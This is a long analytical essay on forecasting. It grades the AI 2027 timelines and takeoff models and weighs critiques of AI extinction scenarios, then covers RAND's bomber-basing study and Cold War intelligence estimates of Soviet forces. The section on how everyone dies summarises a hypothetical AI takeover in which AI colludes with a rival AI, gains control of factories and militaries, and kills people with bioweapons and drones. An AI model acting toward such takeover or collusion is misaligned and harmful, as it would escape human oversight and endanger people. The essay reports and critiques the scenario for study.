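*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its first method extends a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this figure was doubling every four and a half months.

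Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings away, which would take about six years at a steady pace. But he gave a 45 percent chance to a faster trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The same 16 doublings would then take about three years. Taken literally, the faster trend reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, however little the AI could do at the start. So the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and there are only a few data points to test that assumption.

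Their second method starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for each skill the tests leave out. Lifland added 6 months (range 0.8 to 45) for working without clear feedback. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objects that people are bad at listing such gaps and keep finding new ones after closing the old ones. The reply is that earlier tests were more obviously far from the goal, though people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence.

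Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 after feedback, moving his medians from 2027 to 2029 and from 2028 to 2030. In December the authors disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and shifted the median by about nine months. Even before these corrections, the overall forecasts were more cautious than the story. Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch together arrived at 2033.

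*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It estimates how long humans alone would need to reach each later milestone, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median time to the next one, humans alone | Progress multiplier | Median date in the model | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
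| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multipliers allow for bottlenecks. The authors guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. The human-only times are much weaker estimates. The 80 percent range around the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. These numbers reflect the authors' intuitions and uncertainty, and they admit there isn't enough evidence to do much better.

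### How the forecasts have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario. They had expected AI to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but progress was surprisingly slow. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

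*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* got that speed by averaging across categories of prediction, which gave results between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The graders chose the less flattering figure as their headline, which is to their credit. But the predictions for 2025 were largely extrapolations of existing trends, so this tested the easiest part of the scenario.

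Their timelines lengthened and then shortened again. By July 2025 they had moved the model's median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. At the end of the year they replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because newer AI models had kept up METR's faster trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their timelines slightly again.

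The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly defined this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

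Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined score 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. They estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance.

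This is serious evidence, but it comes from one company. 凤凰网 also reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's published version leaves out the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. The forecast doesn't depend entirely on the 80 percent guess, because extending the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, also gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found rapid progress in METR's own tests of public models, although they add that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

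The group updated its forecasts in both directions, as it had promised. Its dates moved several years later and then most of the way back within twenty months. An official who had planned around the December 2025 forecast would have needed a new plan by the following November.

Some outsiders thought the scenario moved much too fast. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that getting AI agents to work would take a decade. Longterm Wiki quotes his remarks from a six-month review by FutureSearch, whose forecasters had always expected AI to take longer. Events in 2026 have so far favoured the shorter timelines.

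### Slower futures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main rival outlook in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because companies and governments adopt new tools slowly even when the tools work. This objection mostly does not apply to the events AI 2027 describes before 2028, since most of the important ones happen inside one company that uses its own AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI research can speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. An actual tenfold speedup in a company's research would settle that question, but faster gains in test scores cannot.

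Other writers describe several possible futures instead of one. The European think tank CFG started from 25 factors that could shape the development of AI and varied the important ones to produce a set of scenarios. Climate scientists and the oil company Shell also use sets of scenarios. A set is better than a single scenario for testing whether a policy would work in different futures, but it is harder to prove wrong, because one of the scenarios will usually look roughly right.

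### How everyone dies

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that machines could become more intelligent than people. But he complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to how the machines would then kill people. He is right about AI 2027, which covers the killing in one paragraph. The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

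Kaveh thinks the authors treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. Moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time whoever plans it, and he doubts that anyone could prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed.

Secrecy matters less in the story than this suggests. By 2030 governments have already let the AI build factories almost everywhere and run their armed forces. The authors say humans probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than two years before the killing starts. If Kaveh is right about the attack, people might survive in a world they no longer run, which would still be an AI catastrophe. His point about materials is a stronger objection to an earlier step, the robot economy that doubles in size in about a year. The authors support that speed by noting that a car factory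 makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But cars can't build a car factory, which also needs machine tools, computer chips and mines.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argues that this conflicts with how far technology has advanced even in the scenario's pessimistic ending. Civilisation can cure most diseases by 2029 in the story, so it ought to be hard to wipe out with a disease. One reply is that the AI supplies the cures and would not supply a defence against itself. This reply works only if no independent group has comparable AI, which the story ensures by having the American and Chinese systems collude. Buterin's objection suggests a policy of keeping strong defensive technology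 in many hands.

### The debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces that month's wave of coverage largely to him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

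After Coxon appeared on television with Anderson Cooper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus treats Coxon as a good witness to what people at the companies think, and Hubinger's post as corroboration, but he sees less reason to trust their views on how the world works outside their technical field. He says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it, and that those who predict it know nothing about how wars work. His distinction is a sound way to weigh the September statements: they established that many insiders were sincerely afraid, but added little evidence about whether their fear was justified.

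Much of the rest was mockery. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares the warnings to an archbishop's sermon of 1014, which announced that the world was nearing its end while Vikings overran England. People can only look back on predictions of the end of the world that failed, so those failures are weak evidence about the next prediction. By Robbins's own account, the Vikings were also a real threat, and the king had prepared badly for them. Marcus also describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported accusation that he was a Democratic operative, neither of which has any bearing on AI.

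The charge that doom talk serves the AI companies deserves more attention. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by Ball, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. If that means the companies invented the story to sell their products, the September evidence contradicts it, because Coxon had given up his job and Hubinger was admitting that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus makes a better argument, which doesn't require anyone to lie. He thinks a decade of warnings has convinced investors that AI is immensely powerful, and so has made OpenAI and Anthropic richer and more dangerous. That is plausible, though he doesn't estimate how much of the money they would have invested anyway.

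The AI 2027 team anticipated the suspicion and wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI". However, one member worked for a venture capital firm with an early stake in Anthropic. Alexander volunteered this information in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That financial interest is a good reason to check the team's numbers, which are public.

Marcus and Franzen also worry about distraction. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people, and Marcus thinks that fantasies about the end of the world have made it harder to deal with harms that AI already causes. This argument is about how to divide attention, so someone could accept it and still believe everything in AI 2027. Their concerns also overlap with the scenario's, since one of the things that goes wrong in it is the concentration of power in one company, which Marcus calls highly dangerous.

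### Officials and the proposed ban

AI 2027 reached senior people quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended it while noting that "nobody has a crystal ball". In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Sixteen months later the Guardian reported that Vance was dismissing AI regulation, so the scenario had evidently not made him want to act on it. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

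Also in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in its headline that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

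That process drives AI 2027, but the British mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965. AI 2027 may have made the process easier for legislators to picture, as *Red Alert* did for accidental war, but its influence is hard to isolate because the bill arrived in the same month as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

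## RAND's systems analysis and the bomber base study

RAND developed systems analysis for choices such as which bombers a government should buy and where it should keep them. A written scenario can show how a war might start, but it can't settle those choices. Systems analysis grew out of wartime operations research, which had improved the use of existing equipment, but systems analysts wanted to compare whole forces that nobody had built yet.

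The analyst first sets an objective, such as destroying a group of targets, and lists the forces that might achieve it. The analyst then uses a model to estimate what each force would cost and how well it would perform against an enemy who fights back. The analyst repeats the comparison under different assumptions, for example by giving the enemy more bombs or the defenders less warning. The force that does best under one set of assumptions may do badly under another, so the analyst looks for one that does well under most of them.

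Setting the objective turned out to be the hardest step. RAND's researchers called it the "specification problem", and it ruined their first large study.

### Paxson's bombers

Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, led a search for the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. His team finished soon after the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Hounshell reports that its calculations covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. The team looked for the combination that would do the most damage per dollar in a single-strike campaign, and chose a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War.

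Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, hated the study. They had hoped RAND would recommend an aircraft far more advanced than anything then flying. Their disappointment was partly a matter of taste, but the study also had a serious fault. It compared 400,000 designs against an objective that left out the scarcest resource, the fissile material that forms the explosive core of an atomic bomb. The United States had little of it, so if a cheap aircraft was shot down on the way to its target, the loss of its bomb would matter much more than the loss of the aircraft.

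RAND's next big analysis, on air defence, also failed to produce a general theory of air warfare. RAND then gave up on such theories and turned to narrower problems where a good answer might be very valuable. Some of its own economists still doubted the method. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that under the conditions of the time, systems analysis might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft.

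### Where to put the bombers

One of the narrower problems was where to base the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that would carry out a nuclear attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the force planned for 1956 to 1961, which would consist mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 carrying an atomic bomb could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and move nearly all of them overseas when war began.

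The team judged each base by its distance from four things: the targets, the best places to enter Soviet defences, the source of supplies, and the points from which the enemy could attack the base. These criteria conflict, since a base close to its targets is also close to Soviet bombers. When the team compared four basing arrangements, it assumed better defences for the overseas bases than the Air Force had planned.

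| Wartime arrangement | How the bombers would reach their targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Short flights | Second best against a light Soviet attack, but as costly as air refuelling against a heavier one |
| Bases overseas, farther back | Longer flights with more refuelling | Worst of the four |
| Bases in the United States, air refuelling | Tanker aircraft refuel the bombers in flight | Less exposed to attack, but very expensive |
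| Bases in the United States, ground refuelling | Short stops at overseas bases, with some help from tankers | Cheapest way to destroy the targets |

Air refuelling was expensive because it required so many tankers. Using it to extend a B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 raised the cost tenfold. Adding a refuelling base overseas raised the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s by only about 15 percent. In a summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one. Stops overseas also allowed bombers to approach from the south in darkness, which would force the Soviet Union to spread out its fighters.

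The other half of the calculation was how many bombers would survive long enough to take off. The team assumed the Soviet Union would use 120 atomic bombs against SAC's bases in the United States. SAC would lose 75 to 85 percent of its medium bombers without adequate warning, but less than 20 percent if crews were warned in time to fly most of them away.

Bombers stationed overseas had little chance of escaping an attack, because about five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea and would get very little warning. Better radar, more interceptors and some protection against blast would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lower the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 percent, which implies that the proportion surviving would double. However, the Soviet Union could cancel much of the gain by building more bombs or larger ones. A bomber would spend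 only two or three hours at a time at a refuelling base close to enemy territory, so an attacker would usually find the base empty.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. They also wanted SAC to evacuate its aircraft automatically whenever radar picked up enough unidentified planes. They suggested a threshold low enough to set off an evacuation two or three times a year, for practice.

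### What the Air Force changed

The study began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) says that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. The team finished in 1953 and presented its results throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. A special Air Force committee reported on the study that September, seven months before the full version came out.

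By early 1954 the Air Force was planning to fly some of its medium-bomber wings from the United States and refuel them overseas. The timing suggests that RAND's briefings probably sped up this change, but the Air Force had other reasons to make it. The final report attributes the change to the growing Soviet stockpile, and the Air Force had already planned to use its heavy bombers in much the same way.

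The Air Force did not do everything RAND wanted. In the 1956 report, RAND still considered SAC highly vulnerable and recommended about fifty further measures, including wider radar coverage, faster evacuation and spare airfields. These would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and less than $60 million of that was needed immediately.

### Why officials took it seriously

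An official could accept the base study's conclusions even if he thought a Soviet attack very improbable. He could still want the bombers he was paying for to survive one, especially if the safer arrangement was also cheaper. Comparing arrangements also made the result less sensitive to some errors. All four arrangements used the same bombers, so if the team had misjudged the overall strength of Soviet air defences, the mistake would have affected all of them in much the same way.

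The team also tested assumptions that counted against its conclusion. The best argument for overseas bases was speed. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) had considered that a force overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home. In the 1954 report, the team assumed that each overseas bomber could fly twice as often, and found that the ground-refuelled force still destroyed targets faster for the same money. Too much of the overseas force's budget went on supplies, defences and bombers that would never leave the ground.

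In another test, ground refuelling remained the best choice when the team increased the Soviet attack on the overseas bases from 30 bombs and 200 bombers to 120 bombs and 400 bombers. The team also acknowledged that operating from overseas bases would look better if Soviet ability to deliver atomic bombs proved much smaller than expected. Two months before the report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, had warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no warning.

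Finally, the Air Force could carry out the recommendation with overseas sites that were already in the plans, roughly the planned number of bombers and somewhat fewer tankers. Unlike Paxson, who had proposed a fleet the pilots didn't want, Wohlstetter offered them a better way to use the one they were getting.

Despite this success, RAND analysts warned that the method could be misused. In 1957, Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann, who credited Wohlstetter's influence in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957), also drew up a list of ten common pitfalls. The best remembered is "modelism", which means becoming more interested in the model than in the world it is supposed to represent. *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), another RAND paper, similarly advised that the question is more important than the model, that formulating the question well is crucial, and that no analysis can consider everything.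 Paxson's study had failed on these points. In *Beware the Pitfalls*, Majone and Quade (1980) were still warning analysts about common errors more than twenty years later.

### Whether the bombers were really vulnerable

The claim that a surprise attack would have wrecked SAC depends on both how easily bombs would destroy parked bombers and whether the Soviet Union could deliver enough bombs without giving warning.

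The evidence on the first question was strong. Aircraft are fragile, and SAC parked them close together to save on construction. In the base study, RAND calculated that one 40-kiloton bomb, dropped with ordinary accuracy, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft exposed on most bases. It also pointed out that several other studies, including one by the Air Defense Command and another by analysts at Air Force headquarters, had found that a feasible attack would be devastating.

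The second question was much more doubtful. In 1954 the team expected the main Soviet long-range bomber of 1956 to be the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29. The Tu-4 could not reach the American bases and return home without refuelling. To mount a mass attack on the United States, the Soviet Union would therefore have had to achieve surprise while either refuelling a large force in the air or sending its crews on one-way flights. RAND said in 1956 that it had deliberately assumed a weaker Soviet Union than American intelligence did. That was a sensible precaution, but its assumption could still have been too high, as the official estimates of Soviet missiles at the end of the decade turned out to be by a wide margin.

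Many people at the time also doubted that Moscow would take such a gamble. In reply, RAND's 1956 report noted that American Army staff at a conference on 26 November 1941 had thought a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards would be too great for Japan. Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60. Most leaned towards the lower figure, but Japan attacked anyway. This one case shows that a government may start a war on odds its enemy considers unacceptable, though it can't show that Soviet leaders would have done the same.

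Another objection was that the United States could avoid the problem by striking first. RAND answered that an American government would need time to consult widely before deciding to do so, and might lose the advantage of surprise. A large but unprotected force would also give the Soviet Union a strong reason to attack before the Americans did. This argument holds even if the Soviet Union was weaker than RAND supposed, because protecting the bombers cost little compared with buying them.

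Hounshell instead criticizes how historians have used the study. He says that treating it as typical of RAND is like describing an elephant from its tail. A fair assessment of systems analysis would include Paxson's failure and the air defence study that followed it, as well as the method's most famous success. RAND's own retrospective, Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, is much more flattering. They count 264 RAND reports from 1951 to 2020 on attacking and defending air bases, and say that RAND sometimes identified threats well before the Air Force acknowledged them.

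### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Wohlstetter (1958) took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in January 1959. He began by complaining that the shock of Sputnik had almost worn off and that Western defence policy had nearly returned to its old assumptions, including that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other.

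Wohlstetter replied that retaliation depended on a series of difficult steps. A force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, and receive the order to retaliate. Its bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets the enemy might have sheltered. Failure at any step would prevent retaliation, so a large arsenal did not guarantee deterrence.

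*The Delicate Balance of Terror* was more alarming than the base study because it concentrated on everything that could go wrong. It also left out the classified calculations, so most readers could not see which dangers were cheap to fix. Some drew conclusions that RAND had rejected. The editors of Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, wrote in their introduction to a reprint that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal", but RAND had told the Air Force in 1956 that simply enlarging an unprotected force did not provide deterrence. When a general objected that Wohlstetter undervalued overseas bases, Wohlstetter replied in the magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered them "indispensable". His study had depended on them for refuelling.

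### Models of AI risk

Some researchers now break a possible AI harm into steps and estimate each one, much as Wohlstetter did with retaliation. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models playing the part of experts make the estimates, using AI systems' scores on two tests of hacking ability. A computer simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainties.

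The model multiplies four estimates together. If AI increased the number of attackers by half and doubled their chance of success, expected damage would triple. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. Such a model is therefore more useful for finding which step matters most than for predicting the total damage. Researchers can at least compare some of its inputs with records of real cyberattacks.

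People modeling an AI catastrophe have no such records, so the takeoff model behind AI 2027 had to rely heavily on its authors' intuitions. Wohlstetter's team did not know how strong the Soviet Union would be either, but its preferred arrangement remained the best when the team assumed four times as many Soviet bombs. AI researchers could likewise use their models to compare two safety measures of equal cost and check whether the same one does better both when progress is fast and when it is slow.

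## Estimates of Soviet missiles and of the spread of nuclear weapons

RAND's study of bomber bases depended on how many bombs and aircraft the Soviet Union would have, which it was the intelligence agencies' job to estimate. From 1950 the agencies set out their agreed judgments in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). Many NIEs gave a number and a date, and enough records are now public to check them, which makes them the easiest Cold War forecasts to grade.

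### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 a CIA memorandum for President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable, though such phrases had no agreed numerical meaning. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA repeated this projection on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later, nearly four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that analysts repeated the mid-1953 date in September, three days before Truman announced the test.

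The forecast relied heavily on estimates of uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Analysts used pre-war geological surveys to estimate how much the Soviet Union could mine, and American experience to estimate how long the rest of the work would take.

The analysts also had evidence to the contrary. A chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts noticed this, but decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore to use all the calcium. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western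 intelligence had no direct evidence of.

The analysts had two indirect measurements that contradicted each other, and they trusted the older one. In their worst case, Soviet scientists would now progress as fast as the Americans had, and even then the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before January 1950.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the later 1950s the agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet forces. Raymond Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that they thought it prudent to lean towards the worst plausible case, because an underestimate might lead to defeat while an overestimate would only waste money. Between 1955 and 1957 they projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. By 1958,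 photographs from the U-2 spy plane and a CIA study of Soviet aircraft factories had shown that the projections were too high.

A "missile gap" soon replaced it. Until 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In December the agencies estimated that it would have 100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but in 1961 it had four.

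Nobody had seen an operational launch site. The analysts had radar and radio evidence from test flights, rough figures for factory capacity, and the boasts of Khrushchev, who announced in 1959 that his country had organised mass production of missiles. They filled the gaps with assumptions, at first that the Soviet Union was running a crash programme. According to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the agencies based the low figure in their early 1960 estimate on the output of one factory and the high figure on the output of two.

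US intelligence agencies sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When the Soviet Union stopped testing its missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959, Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical problems. By June 1961 the agencies disagreed even about how many missiles the Soviet Union already had.

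| Source of the figure, June 1961 | Missiles in mid-1961 | Missiles in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| Main text of the estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The Air Force could expect a larger budget if the Soviet force was large, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had good reason to give low figures. Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack the Eisenhower administration. Khrushchev also gained, because the bluff made him look stronger during the dispute over Berlin. These interests fit the order of the estimates in the table, but they don't explain why all the estimates were too high. In 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961.

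Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missile branch, instead considered the work involved, and concluded that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody could find signs of activity on that scale. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force answered, correctly, that U-2 flights had missed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the failure to find missiles did not settle how many the Soviets had.

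In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By that summer satellite photographs had identified two real missile complexes and shown that other suspected sites were harmless or barely begun. In September a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet Union had at most 25 working launch pads, and the intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate. Bird and Bird think the United States had probably been ahead since 1959. The lack of visible missiles became good evidence that there were few only once the search had covered most of the places where they could be.

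### The forecasts that were too low

The agencies also made large underestimates. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and then stop, but it built 709. They had made a similar mistake about medium-range bombers, expecting the force to level off at about 700 when it grew to more than twice that. Garthoff blames "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an opponent sees things as you do. Americans worried most about weapons that could reach America and thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, while Soviet planners had American nuclear forces near their borders and wanted weapons that could hit them.

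British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans. They estimated Soviet intercontinental missiles more accurately than the Americans did, but estimated shorter-range missiles poorly, which also suggests that assumptions mattered as much as evidence.

After the missile gap, the Americans also underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. Even the Air Force had forecast no more than 900. The estimators had reasoned that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with a few hundred well-protected missiles because that was enough to deter an attack. But the United States was building more than 1,000, even though its main aim was also to deter an attack.

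### Team B

These low forecasts strengthened the case of critics who thought the CIA was complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment that members of a presidential advisory board had proposed. A panel of outsiders known for their hard-line views, later called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, would see the same secret material as the official estimators and write a rival estimate.

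Team B's main report focused on what Soviet leaders wanted, which the team inferred from Soviet military writings and the growth of Soviet forces. The team concluded that the leaders were preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable, and warned that within ten years they might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly.

Garthoff finds that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also predicted a mobile missile defence system, which never appeared, and exaggerated the accuracy of two large missiles. It denied that economic problems would restrain the military build-up, just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was offering disarmament. Garthoff had once helped to write NIEs and was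 hardly neutral, but his case rests mostly on numbers that anyone can check.

One of Team B's arguments was bad even without hindsight. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B treated this lack of evidence as ominous. Finding such a system would also have been alarming, so by this reasoning no observation could lower the estimate.

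Soviet documents have since suggested a more mundane explanation for the build-up. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *the soviet missile threat* (2008) quotes the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, who attributes it mainly to the inertia of the military industries and the lack of any means of restraining them. Team B had inferred a plan from the size of the arsenal, but unrestrained industries can produce a large arsenal without one.

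An outside challenge to an official forecast is still a good idea. This one was flawed because everyone on the panel already believed the estimates were too mild, so it tested for only one kind of error.

### The CIA grades itself

In April 1989 the CIA reviewed its past forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found that every National Intelligence Estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 U.S. intelligence agencies predicted that it would replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent. The agencies had also forecast when 17 weapon systems would enter service. Ten of the dates were too early, six were accurate and one was too late.

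Forecasts of the total number of missiles and bombers were accurate throughout the 1970s, largely because an arms control agreement had capped them and the analysts correctly assumed that Moscow would comply. Forecasts of warheads also looked accurate, but in the mid-1970s this was because two errors roughly cancelled out. The analysts overestimated how quickly new missiles would arrive, and they expected each submarine missile to carry only half as many warheads as it did.

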